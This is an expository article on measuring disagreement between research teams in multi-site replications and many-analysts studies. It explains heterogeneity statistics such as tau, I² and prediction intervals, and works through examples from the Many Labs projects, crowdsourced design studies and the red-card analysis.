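# Many-analysts and multi-site replication studies as measures of disagreement between teams

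## How differences between teams are measured

In multi-site replications and many-analysts studies, several independent teams work on one question so that anyone can compare their answers. Laboratories in a multi-site replication run the same protocol on their own participants. Teams in a many-analysts study all use the same data, but each chooses its own analysis. Researchers in psychology, economics, neuroscience and ecology have run such projects to learn how much a published result depends on who produced it. The same issue comes up when several organizations test one AI model and publish different scores.

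When two competent teams report different numbers for the same thing, part of the difference is due to chance, because each team observed a limited set of cases and a new sample would have changed its number a little even if the team had done everything else the same way. The rest comes from differences in whom the teams recruited, how they designed the experiment, and how they analyzed the data. Two numbers alone provide very little information about how large each part is. With more teams and a sound standard error from each, we can calculate the size of both parts, though the estimates are rough when there are few teams.

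### What the teams share and what they choose

A project can detect only the differences that arise from what its organisers allow to vary. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) classifies variation in results beyond chance by the stage of research left open. If every laboratory follows the same protocol and analysis plan but tests new participants, this variation reflects differences between the groups of people tested and is called population heterogeneity. If teams devise their own experiments on the same question, and the organisers randomly assign participants from one pool to those experiments, it is design heterogeneity. If teams receive the same data and choose how to analyse it, it is analytical heterogeneity.

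Ordinary studies differ from one another in population, design and analysis all at once. Holzmeister and colleagues assume that the total variance is the sum of the variances from these three sources. The categories can overlap. With survey or administrative data, choosing a comparison group could count as design or analysis, and Holzmeister and colleagues treat every decision after the choice of raw data as analysis.

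An *analysis path* is the full sequence of choices that leads from raw data to a reported result. In *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2021) describe an analyst who makes four decisions with two options each, which gives 16 possible paths. Ten such decisions would give 1,024. The paths may all lead to the same conclusion, or some may lead to the opposite one, and an analyst who follows only one path cannot tell which is the case. They cite two articles in *Surgery* that used the same dataset to study whether using a retrieval bag during keyhole removal of the appendix reduces infections. The articles differed in which patients they included, how they measured the outcome and which background variables they adjusted for. One concluded that the bag reduced infections, and the other concluded that it did not.

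In a *multiverse analysis*, a single team lists the analysis choices it considers defensible and runs every combination. This shows how much results could vary across the listed choices, whereas a many-analysts study shows how much they vary when researchers make their own choices. Holzmeister and colleagues describe a many-analysts study as a weighted multiverse, in which each combination counts as often as analysts pick it. A multiverse can therefore show an alarmingly wide spread because of combinations that hardly anyone would use, and it can miss choices that the team didn't think to list.

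Some differences between paths lie in the *estimand*, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate, rather than in the method. A loosely worded question can lead two teams to different estimands. For example, "Does the treatment prevent infections?" might mean infections before discharge or within a month, among all patients or only those at high risk. Two teams that choose different versions may report different numbers even though neither has made a mistake. Auspurg and Bruderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed a widely noted many-analysts study and attributed most of its disagreement to differences in estimands. Once they specified a clear question and a precise quantity, results varied only within a narrow range.

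Concern that results depend on who does the analysis predates these projects. Aczel and colleagues recount that in 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society had four scholars independently translate an unseen Assyrian inscription, to check that anybody could read the language, and the translations agreed almost perfectly. In statistics, the economist Edward Leamer urged his colleagues in 1983 to study how fragile their estimates were under other reasonable specifications. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn wrote in 2011 of "researcher degrees of freedom", the undisclosed choices that let a team reach a significant result from almost any data. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who described the problem as a "garden of forking paths", added in 2014 that it does not require bad faith, because a researcher who runs only one analysis may still have chosen it based on the data.

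### The random-effects model

To separate luck from team differences, statisticians borrow a model from meta-analysis, the practice of pooling results from several studies. Each team's result is a sum:

estimate = common mean + team deviation + sampling error

or, for team *i*, yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ. The common mean μ is the average answer over teams of this kind. The deviation uᵢ is the amount by which team *i* would still miss that average if it had unlimited cases. The last term is the error due to the particular cases the team happened to get. Its standard deviation is σ, the size of the *sampling error*, and the standard error that a team publishes is an estimate of σ. The variance of the deviations is the *between-team variance*, τ², also called heterogeneity. Its square root τ is in the units of the result.

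Analysts usually give the deviations a normal distribution, mostly for convenience. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, call this a strong assumption that seldom has convincing evidence behind it. They also reject the common idea that the studies must be a random sample from a population of studies. In their Bayesian reading, the model instead needs a judgement of exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results, nobody has grounds to expect one particular team to come out higher than another. If one laboratory is known to score answers more leniently, that judgement fails, and the scoring rule belongs in the model as an explanatory variable.

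Higgins and colleagues split each study's underlying value into a part due to real diversity, such as other participants or another outcome measure, and a part due to bias, but concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The model does not separate them, so a large τ does not prove that any team did poor work. A bias shared by all the teams shifts μ without changing τ, so τ can be small even when the teams are wrong. The model also assumes that the teams' sampling errors are independent, which is false when they all analyse the same dataset.

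### Five teams

Five teams report 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, each with a standard error of 0.10. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 0.40. If all five teams were estimating the same value, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.23.

Cochran's Q turns that comparison into a test. Take each team's distance from the mean, divide it by the standard error, square it, and add up the results:

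Q = (−2)² + (−1)² + 0² + 1² + 2² = 10

If the teams' results differed only by chance, Q would average 4, the number of teams minus one (its degrees of freedom), and would be 10 or more about 4% of the time.

The usual formula for τ², which Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird proposed in 1986, divides the excess of Q over 4 by a term that depends on the precision of the teams' estimates. Here the excess is 6 and the term is 400, so τ² is 0.015. When all standard errors are equal, subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the estimates gives the same result. The five estimates have a variance of 0.025, and the sampling variance is 0.10² = 0.010, which leaves 0.015. The square root of 0.015 gives τ = 0.12.

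The plain standard deviation of the five estimates is 0.16, which is larger than τ because it also includes variation due to chance. For this reason, Higgins and colleagues warn against using a histogram of reported values to judge the spread of true ones. The same caution applies to any measure of raw spread, including the interquartile range across teams, which some many-analysts studies report as a "nonstandard error".

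Two further measures express the between-team variance relative to the sampling error:

I² = τ² / (σ² + τ²) = 0.015 / 0.025 = 60%

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²) = √(0.025 / 0.010) = 1.58

I² is the share of the variance among the estimates that comes from differences between teams. H, the *heterogeneity factor*, is what a team must multiply its standard error by to include the between-team variance. For example, if H is 1.6, a team that would report a standard error of 0.10 when publishing alone should use 0.16 when treating its result as an estimate of the average over teams.

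H matters most to a reader who has only one team's result. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level should find one 5% of the time. If the question is whether the effect exists on average across teams, the formulas in Holzmeister and colleagues imply that this error rate rises to about 22% at H = 1.58 and 33% at H = 2. In their example, 30% of the hypotheses under test are true and each study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. A significant result then makes the hypothesis 88.5% likely if teams do not differ, and 49.2% likely if H is 2. Holzmeister and colleagues see no obvious reason to care about one analysis more than about the whole set of equally justifiable ones, which is their answer to the objection that a study's conclusions apply only to its own design and analysis. They make an exception for populations, because a researcher may well want to know about only one.

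### What a sixth team would find

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the true value of a new, similar team with a stated probability. Higgins and colleagues proposed the standard version, which is

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the common mean, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom for *k* teams. In the example, SE² is 0.025/5 = 0.005 and t is 3.18, so the 95% interval is 0.30 ± 3.18 × √0.020, or about −0.15 to 0.75. The interval is so wide because five teams are too few to estimate μ or τ precisely. If both were known exactly, 95% of teams would fall between 0.06 and 0.54.

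This interval is for the result the sixth team would get with unlimited cases. Its published result will also include chance error. If its standard error is again 0.10, the same reasoning gives a range of −0.25 to 0.85 for the published result. Readers need this wider range to judge whether a new report is out of line with the old ones.

The confidence interval for the common mean is narrower than the prediction interval because it reflects only uncertainty about the mean. With thousands of teams, it would shrink almost to a point even if the teams' results differed as much as before. Higgins and colleagues built an artificial set of 80 widely varying studies whose mean and standard error match those of eight real trials with no measurable heterogeneity. The two sets would look identical in a report that gave only the mean and its confidence interval.

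A single prediction interval from a handful of teams deserves little trust. The *k* − 2 degrees of freedom are partly a convention. Higgins and colleagues called the choice a compromise, and Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, find no convincing theoretical basis for it. Some software uses the normal distribution instead, which would narrow the five-team interval to 0.02 to 0.58 and exclude zero. Mátrai and colleagues also simulated how much of the true distribution such intervals cover. With five studies and strong heterogeneity, the method whose average coverage stayed closest to 95% covered more than 99% of the true values in 60% of runs. A few intervals covered as little as 20 to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. So a 95% interval from five teams is usually too wide but occasionally far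 too narrow, and its user cannot tell which.

It helps to publish the uncertainty in τ, as *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) recommends. For the five teams, a standard method gives a 95% confidence interval for τ of 0 to about 0.44, which covers everything from perfect agreement to differences larger than the effect. The interval includes zero even though the Q test gave 4%, because it leaves only 2.5% at each end.

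Chatfield and colleagues also advise authors to report τ instead of τ², since few readers can picture a variance. For ratios, such as odds ratios, τ is calculated from logarithms, so exp(τ) is the useful figure. In their example of 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, exp(τ) is 1.75, so about two thirds of the true risk ratios lie between the average divided by 1.75 and the average times 1.75.

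### Why I² and H grow with sample size

If each of the five teams collects four times as many cases, its standard error halves to 0.05. If everything else about the teams stays the same, τ is still 0.12. The sampling variance drops from 0.010 to 0.0025, so I² rises to 0.015/0.0175 = 86% and H rises to √7 = 2.65. Both rise even though the published estimates would tend to lie closer together, because they contain less sampling error.

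| Standard error of each team | τ | I² | H | Teams with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 27% | 1.17 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 60% | 1.58 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 86% | 2.65 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.025 | 0.12 | 96% | 5.00 | 5 of 5 |

(The last column supposes five estimates evenly spaced around 0.30, with the variance that the model predicts, and a test at the 5% level.)

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed that I² rises with trial size even when the between-trial variance stays the same. They started from a meta-analysis of 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks and simulated larger versions of the trials, holding that variance constant. At the original size I² was 18.6% and H was 1.11. With 64 times the precision I² reached 96.0% and H 4.98, while the estimate of τ² moved only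 from 0.018 to 0.028. They drew new results at each size instead of just shrinking the standard errors, because a larger trial's result also tends to fall closer to that trial's true value. In a sample of real meta-analyses, I² was also higher where the studies were larger, even after they adjusted for τ.

Simonsohn (2017), in *"Many Labs" Overestimated The Importance of Hidden Moderators*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, pointed out that any difference between laboratories, however trivial, can bring I² close to 100% if the samples are big enough. He compared a high I² to learning that a woman owns something that is 60% gold, without learning whether it is an earring or a statue. The objection also applies to H, which is I² on another scale (H = 1/√(1 − I²)). It also undermines the usual labels of small, medium and large heterogeneity for I² values of 25%, 50% and 75% (H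 values of 1.15, 1.41 and 2.00). In the table, heterogeneity goes from small to large when only the teams' sample size changes. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a 2026 review, finds no theoretical justification for such fixed thresholds.

τ measures how far apart the teams are. At τ = 0.12, two teams picked at random would differ by about 0.14 on average even if both had unlimited data. Whether 0.14 is a lot depends on the subject, and Rücker and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand what counts as a large difference on the scale of the outcome. Reviewers of medical trials might decide, for instance, that odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 are too far apart to pool. More data per team does not reduce τ, so halving every standard error in the example narrows the prediction interval only from (−0.15, 0.75) to (−0.13, 0.73). Fifty teams with the original standard errors would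 narrow it to about (0.05, 0.55).

I² and H still have one advantage because they have no units. Holzmeister and colleagues relied mainly on H because the studies they reviewed measured effects on different scales, where values of τ are not comparable. Anyone comparing H across projects should also look at the sample sizes.

τ is also unreliable if the standard errors are wrong, because it is calculated from the same quantities as I². Simonsohn took four questions from Many Labs, a multi-site replication with more than 30 laboratories, and shuffled the laboratory labels among participants so that no real difference between laboratories could remain. The usual test should then have found heterogeneity in 5% of the shuffled datasets, but it did so in 20% for one question and in 46 to 49% for the other three. He suspected that the cause was either the odd distribution of the answers or the heavy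 cleaning of the data, but did not establish which.

### Counting significant results

Accounts of disagreement between teams often give only the number of teams that found a significant effect. This can exaggerate disagreement. If two teams report effects of 0.19 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.10, only the second is significant at the 5% level, which requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The teams then count as disagreeing, though their results are practically the same. Counting significant results can also hide disagreement, because estimates of 0.20 and 0.50 with that same standard error are both significant and count as agreeing, though one is two and a half times the other.

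Larger samples make the teams in the table appear to agree more when judged by the count of significant results, but to disagree more when judged by I². With standard errors of 0.20, two of the five teams find a significant effect and I² is 27%. With standard errors of 0.05, all five do and I² is 86%. The disagreement between teams is the same in both cases, with τ at 0.12.

If teams report only a verdict, τ also can't be computed afterwards. Holzmeister and colleagues had to leave a brain-imaging project with 70 teams out of their estimates because its main outcome was a yes or no on each hypothesis, with no effect size.

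## Many laboratories collecting new data

Psychologists began running multi-site replications largely because of arguments over failed replications. When a laboratory repeats a published experiment and finds no effect, the original researchers can reply that the effect depends on something that differed the second time, such as the students who took part or the room they sat in. Psychologists call such an unrecognised condition a hidden moderator. A single failed replication can't rule one out. But if thirty laboratories run the same experiment and the condition differs between them, their results should vary more than chance alone would explain.

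### How a Many Labs project runs

The best-known projects are the Many Labs series, which began with *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014). Organisers first choose published findings to repeat. They prefer experiments that are short and cheap to run, because participants usually complete several in one session. They then prepare one set of materials for everybody. In the first project, all participants saw the same pages in a web browser, whether in a laboratory or at home.

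Each laboratory recruits its own participants, mostly students at its university, and records details of the setting. The organisers register the analysis plan in advance, and a central team applies it to the data from every site. This gives one estimate and one standard error per site for each effect. The team uses these to calculate Q, τ and I², excluding the original study.

A Registered Replication Report works in much the same way, except that the laboratories repeat only one finding. In both formats, every laboratory uses the same design and analysis, so any variance between teams must come from who took part, where and when they did so, and who ran the session.

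### What the first three projects found

*Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) reanalysed the first three Many Labs projects. The table uses counts from this reanalysis, except for the numbers of samples and countries in Many Labs 2, which come from the project itself.

| Project | Samples | Countries | Effects | Average participants per effect |
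|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 1 (2014) | 36 | 10 | 16 | 5,975 |
| Many Labs 2 (2018) | 125 | 36 | 28 | 6,570 |
| Many Labs 3 (2016) | 21 | 2 | 10 | 2,845 |

Many Labs 1 covered 13 findings and had 6,344 participants. One finding was anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The project tested it with four questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and the table counts each question as a separate effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues judged that ten of the 13 findings replicated consistently and one weakly. The two that did not replicate were that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative and that seeing money makes them more supportive of the existing social system.

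The Everest question varied most between sites. Its average effect was 2.41 in units of Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, and τ was 0.69. If the sites' true effects are normally distributed, 95% of them would lie between about 1.1 and 3.8. Anchoring works throughout that range, but the effect is more than three times as large at the top as at the bottom. For the flag and money effects, the estimate of τ was zero. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues also compared laboratory with online samples and American with foreign ones, and found that these conditions mostly made no difference. They concluded that whether a finding replicates depends more on the finding than on the sample or setting.

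In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) studied variation between sites on a larger scale. They sent the protocols for 28 findings to peer review before collecting data, and ran each protocol in about half of their 125 samples, which comprised 15,305 participants. Fifteen findings replicated at the 5% significance level, and 14 did at the 0.01% level. The median effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

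The Q test detected heterogeneity in 11 of the 28 effects. Klein, Vianello and colleagues described the heterogeneity as moderate for one effect, where τ was above 0.20, and slight for eight others, where τ was near or slightly above 0.10. Most of the 11 were among the largest effects in the project, and only one had an average near zero. Results varied little between laboratory and online tasks or with the order of the tasks.

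"Slight" may understate the variation in those eight findings. The project converted nearly all its results to correlation coefficients, and for small effects a correlation is about half the corresponding Cohen's d. A τ of 0.10 is therefore roughly 0.20 in d, which is larger than the project's median effect. However, the variation was concentrated in findings with larger effects, where a difference of 0.20 in either direction matters less.

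In the experiment with the largest τ, participants saw a map of a fictional city and marked where a rich or a poor person might live. The average correlation was 0.20 and τ was 0.25, so if the true effects were normally distributed, about a fifth of sites would have one in the opposite direction. Another experiment tested whether people judge a harmful side effect to be more intentional than a helpful one. The average was 0.67 and τ was 0.15, so practically every site would find the effect. Yet I² was higher here (93%) than in the map experiment (89%), because the estimates had less sampling error.

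Ebersole and colleagues designed Many Labs 3 to test whether results change over the academic semester, because many psychologists suspect that students who sign up late take less care. They found little sign that timing altered the experimental effects. Differences between sites were also small. In the reanalysis by Olsson-Collentine and colleagues, the confidence interval for τ included zero for all ten effects. One of the ten was the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a printed word if the word spells a different colour. The Stroop effect was large, with a correlation of 0.41, and its estimated τ was zero with an upper limit of 0.03.

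### Varying the protocol: Many Labs 4 and 5

Researchers whose findings failed to replicate have often said that the replicators misunderstood the experiment and should have consulted someone who knew it. A shared protocol doesn't answer this complaint, because a poor protocol would make the effect too small at every site without increasing τ.

Many Labs 4, which Klein and colleagues published in 2022, tested whether the original authors' involvement helps a replication succeed. The laboratories tried to replicate a finding from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their own culture's values more strongly. Some laboratories used a protocol prepared with the original authors' advice, while others developed their own from the published description. The 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions, could not reproduce the finding with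 either kind of protocol, so the results could not show whether expert advice improves a replication.

Many Labs 5 (2020) repeated ten studies whose original authors had objected beforehand to the design of their replications in an earlier project. Only one of those ten replications had produced a significant result. Ebersole and colleagues revised the protocols, put them through formal peer review, and ran the old and new versions side by side, typically in six or seven laboratories per study. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

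The results make it hard to blame these failures on careless replicators. They are weaker evidence that protocol details don't matter in general, because nearly all the effects were close to zero whatever the protocol. A fairer test would vary the protocol for an effect that every laboratory can produce.

### Heterogeneity across 68 effects

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues combined the first three Many Labs projects with ten Registered Replication Reports, for a total of 68 effects from social and cognitive psychology. Heterogeneity was significant in 20 of them by the Q test. When they rounded each I² to the nearest of 0, 25, 50 and 75%, it was 0% for 31 effects, 25% for 18, 50% for seven and 75% for 12.

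A non-significant Q test is poor evidence that sites agree exactly. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues simulated each project with its actual number of sites and participants to estimate its statistical power, the probability that the Q test detects heterogeneity of a given size. For an I² of 25%, power averaged only 43% and ranged from 21 to 58%, so even a project with dozens of laboratories would usually miss heterogeneity that small. For an I² of 50%, power averaged 90%.

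Some of the 48 non-significant effects probably do vary a little between sites. Of these, 32 had an estimated τ above zero. If none of them truly varied, the chance rates that Olsson-Collentine and colleagues give imply that about 21 would. (This treats the effects as independent, which is not quite right, since many came from the same participants.)

Larger effects varied more across laboratories. Among the 43 effects that could be expressed as standardised mean differences, the correlation between the size of the average effect and τ was 0.77. Leaving out the four anchoring questions, which had extreme values of both, reduced it to 0.74. In the 22 cases where the average effect was not significantly different from zero, τ averaged 0.018 and was estimated at exactly zero in 14.

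Measurement error could make larger effects vary more between sites. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is the same everywhere, but the questionnaires are more reliable at some sites than at others, so the observed correlation is 60, 70 or 80% of the true one. If the true correlation is 0.50, the observed correlations at the three sites will be 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. If it is 0.30, they will be 0.18, 0.21 and 0.24, which are closer together. If it is zero, they will all be zero. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues could not check this for their 68 effects because they had no reliability figures, but they expect reliability to differ only modestly when all the laboratories use the same materials.

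Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found no type of experiment that was consistently heterogeneous. Experiments that exposed people to a cue before a judgement included some of the most variable effects and some of the least variable. Several of the variable ones involved American subject matter, which might explain the variation. People who live near Chicago are more likely to know its population and so need an anchor less, and one of the experiments asked about free speech, which Americans often argue about. The researchers acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

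They recommend that researchers who know nothing specific about an effect assume that minor changes in sample and setting cause little or no heterogeneity. They also infer that if the average effect across sites is zero, the effect probably doesn't exist at any site, but they limit this inference to studies that share a protocol.

### The dispute over close replications

Studies that use the same materials and procedure are called close, direct or exact replications. An ordinary meta-analysis pools published studies that address the same topic with different materials, measures and participants. Linden and Hönekopp (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Research Results as a New Perspective*, measured heterogeneity in both, using Cohen's d. Heterogeneity (τ) averaged 0.09 in 57 sets of close replications and 0.33 in 150 meta-analyses.

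Some of that gap arises because the meta-analyses dealt with larger effects, but adjusting for effect size only brings their average τ down to 0.27. Combining unrelated studies isn't the main cause either, since τ still averaged 0.29 in the 58 meta-analyses with the narrowest inclusion criteria. Linden and Hönekopp also divided the studies in each of 22 large meta-analyses by the strongest moderator reported. Within the resulting groups, τ averaged 0.33, compared with 0.37 for the undivided sets. Most of the variation in published psychology therefore has no known explanation.

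Researchers disagree about whether the much smaller variation in close replications matters. McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, regard it as a lower bound, because some variation remained even though the organisers of these projects did everything they could to make the sites alike. In Many Labs 1, I² averaged 40% over the 14 effects that replicated. McShane and colleagues also cite an analysis of the 1,000 participants whom that project recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They took part across seven days, with the same materials and no local staff. When the analysts treated each day as a separate laboratory, nine of the 14 effects still had an I² above zero, with an average of 21%.

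McShane and colleagues add that standard estimates of heterogeneity tend to be too low when there are few laboratories, and that the Q test often fails to detect it. They argue that because no two psychological studies are identical, researchers should assume some heterogeneity unless there is good evidence against it.

The average of 40% depends heavily on a few effects. For Many Labs 1, Olsson-Collentine and colleagues report I² values from 65 to 91% for three of the anchoring questions and a question about free speech. The average for the other ten effects is 25%.

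In *Heterogeneity Is Replicable*, a post on Data Colada, Simmons and Simonsohn (2019) challenged the Mechanical Turk result. I² cannot go below zero, so its average will be positive even if the true effect does not vary. Simonsohn had already shown with shuffled data that the usual calculation finds too much heterogeneity in some Many Labs questions. When he and Simmons simulated the seven days with no true differences between them, I² averaged 24%, slightly more than the 21% in the real data. I think any claim about small heterogeneity needs this kind of check.

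They made a similar point about two Registered Replication Reports that McShane and colleagues had cited as moderately heterogeneous. The five heterogeneity tests in those projects gave p-values of 0.045, 0.045, 0.056, 0.393 and 0.662. At least six other projects, which McShane and colleagues did not cite on this point, found no significant heterogeneity.

Simmons and Simonsohn also ran their own experiment, based on an old demonstration that people shown a jagged shape and a rounded one nearly always match the name "Maluma" to the rounded shape and "Takiti" to the jagged one. They replaced the two words with 50 pairs of Dutch first names, each with one girl's name and one boy's, and counted each pair as a study. About 100 people rated each pair. The effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.71 in Cohen's d, and I² was 78%, as high as in a typical psychological meta-analysis. Almost two years later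 they ran all 50 studies again. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.77, close to the 0.79 expected if they differed only through sampling error. Each study was repeatable, although the 50 differed a lot from one another.

In this case, results varied among studies that visibly differed but not among studies that looked identical. A high I² in a meta-analysis is evidence of the first kind of variation but is little evidence of the second. However, one quick task on one website is an easy case for repeatability.

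Stanley and Doucouliagos, in *What differences in heterogeneity can tell us about research*, replied that they accept all this about exact replications but are concerned with the difference between an original study's result and those of its replications. They compared 30 pairs of results from Many Labs 2 and removed the part of the difference due to sampling error, which left a standard deviation of 0.49 in Cohen's d. They calculated that, with this much variation, a replication has only a 32% chance of falling within 0.2 of the original result even if both samples are huge.

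But most of these differences go in one direction. Three quarters of the replications in Many Labs 2 found smaller effects than the originals, and the medians differ by 0.45. If the mean difference is also about 0.45, it accounts for more than four fifths of the variance that Stanley and Doucouliagos measured, and the standard deviation around it is only about 0.2. A consistent drop of that size looks more like inflated original results than effects that vary unpredictably from place to place. Stanley and Doucouliagos attribute it to publication bias, questionable research practices and unnoticed differences in method, so their disagreement with Simmons and Simonsohn is partly about what to call heterogeneity.

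Marcel van Assen, a co-author of the survey of 68 effects, has called the belief that heterogeneity is everywhere in psychology "a myth (and mystery)". The evidence mostly supports him for studies that share a protocol, with anchoring and a handful of other effects as exceptions, but not for studies designed independently, where τ is about three times as large. It is hard to tell from published studies how much of this heterogeneity is due to design, because they also differ in participants, in analysis, and in how hard the researchers looked for a significant result.

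### One question, many designs

To measure design heterogeneity on its own, organisers randomly assign participants from one pool to experiments that different teams have devised.

Landy and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, recruited 15 research teams to design studies of five questions about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit cognition. The teams produced 12 or 13 designs for each question. To study trust in negotiations, for instance, a team has to invent a situation, decide what the other party does, and choose how to measure trust. More than 15,000 people, in two separate samples, then completed one randomly chosen design per question.

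For four of the five questions, at least one team's materials produced a significant effect in one direction and another team's produced one in the opposite direction. The question with the narrowest range of results still had estimates from −0.37 to 0.26 in Cohen's d, a span of 0.63. Each version had roughly 580 participants per sample, which implies a standard error of about 0.08, and 13 results with that standard error would typically span 0.28 by chance alone. The observed span corresponds to a τ of about 0.17. Estimating τ from a range is crude, but τ would presumably be larger for the other four questions.

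Landy and colleagues attributed practically none of the variation in effect sizes to the teams' skill at designing experiments. If skill had been the cause, a team whose materials produced strong effects for one question should have tended to produce them for the others. Other scientists who saw the materials could predict, to some extent, which versions of a study would yield larger effects, so at least part of the variation comes from features that an expert can recognise in advance.

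Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, used more designs to study a single question, whether competition makes people behave less morally. Teams submitted 95 experimental designs. The organisers selected 45 at random and randomly allocated 18,123 online participants to them. On average, competition had a small negative effect on moral behaviour.

The results varied across designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated the effects in two ways, which gave Q values of 181.1 and 161.5. If all the designs had the same true effect, the expected value would be 44. Dividing each Q by 44 and taking the square root gives heterogeneity factors of 2.0 and 1.9. With about 400 participants per design, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.10 in Cohen's d, so τ is between 0.16 and 0.18.

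That is about twice the average τ that Linden and Hönekopp found in close replications, and the contrast is sharper for small effects. When laboratories shared a protocol and the average effect was near zero, τ was nearly zero too. Here the average effect was also small, but τ was not. If the average is −0.10 and τ is 0.17, more than a quarter of designs have a positive true effect. A near-zero average therefore suggests no effect at any site when laboratories share one protocol, but when they use many designs, it may be the average of real effects in different directions.

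Holzmeister and colleagues found the same ordering across a wider set of projects, with less variation between populations than between designs.

### What the variance includes

Random assignment lets the organisers attribute the variation to the designs, but not to particular features of the designs. Two experiments on competition may differ simultaneously in the stakes, the task, the kind of immoral act available and the wording of the instructions. They may also differ in estimand, since cheating for money and refusing to share a prize are both "moral behaviour" and competition could affect them differently. With 45 designs and dozens of differences between them, a regression on design features would have little data for separating the effects of each feature. Identifying the features responsible would take a further experiment that changes one feature at a time.

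Projects of this kind also provide little evidence about other populations. Huber and colleagues drew the participants for all 45 experiments from one online pool, and the designs that produced the largest effects there might not do so in other groups.

When laboratories share a protocol, τ likewise combines several causes. Sites differ in their participants, language, room, time of year and the staff who run the session. An organiser cannot tell from a large τ whether the students or the experimenters were responsible, because each site has its own students and its own experimenters. Comparing groups of sites helps only with recorded conditions. *Beyond reweighting* used 680 studies from 65 sites, including those of Many Labs 1, to test whether recorded differences between participants account for differences in results. Adjusting for those participant differences often did not fully explain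 why results differed.

To separate the causes, the organisers would have to control them, for example by sending the same experimenters to several universities or having two teams recruit from one pool of students. The Mechanical Turk analysis comes closest to this because it involved no local staff or rooms, and it found no more variation between days than chance would produce.

τ may also be small because the sites differed little. In all ten Registered Replication Reports, all or nearly all the samples consisted of students, and most of the reports set an age range such as 18 to 25. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, acknowledge that multi-site samples come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and that heterogeneity may be greater elsewhere.

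Many Labs 2 found little difference between samples from different cultures, and researchers often cite it as evidence that culture hardly matters. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a reanalysis of its data, found that the samples varied little in culture and that the project had low power to detect cultural differences. Other ways of measuring culture raised the estimated differences slightly but did not overturn the original conclusion. To settle the matter, a project would need to test effects that should depend on culture and recruit people who differ in the relevant way, rather than students at universities in different countries.

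## Many teams analysing one dataset

When every team receives the same dataset, differences in participants or experimental design cannot explain why their results differ, so the remaining explanation is how each team analysed the data. Chance also explains less of the disagreement than it would if each team had collected its own data, because a fluke in the shared data tends to push all the teams' estimates in the same direction.

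### Referees and red cards

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match and leaves his team one player short.

A sports-statistics company supplied records of 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13. Each of the 146,028 rows in the file covers one player and one referee, with the number of matches in which they met and the number of red cards the referee gave him. The rows go back over each player's whole career and involve 3,147 referees. Two raters who did not know the research question judged skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale, and their ratings correlated at 0.92. The file also lists position, height, weight,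 age, goals, club, league and several other details. (It is public, and researchers have since given it to AI agents as well.)

The organisers recruited analysts through Twitter, blogs and word of mouth. Seventy-seven researchers expressed interest, and most formed teams. Of the 33 teams that submitted a first analysis, 29 finished. These 29 teams had 61 analysts, from doctoral students to full professors. The teams first worked independently. The organisers then circulated descriptions of everyone's methods, without the results, and each team received comments from about five others before it submitted a final analysis. The teams then saw all the results and argued about them by email. These exchanges should, if anything, have made the analyses more similar.

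The 29 teams used 21 different sets of covariates, the background variables that an analysis adjusts for. Every team accounted for the number of matches, but only one other variable, the player's position, appeared in more than half of the analyses. The statistical techniques ranged from a simple rank correlation to multilevel and Bayesian models.

Silberzahn and colleagues converted the results to odds ratios, which here are the odds of a very dark-skinned player being sent off divided by the odds for a very light-skinned player. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, so if referees send off a very light-skinned player in 4 of every 1,000 matches, they would send off a very dark-skinned one in about 5.2. Estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found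 a significant positive relationship, and the other nine found no significant relationship.

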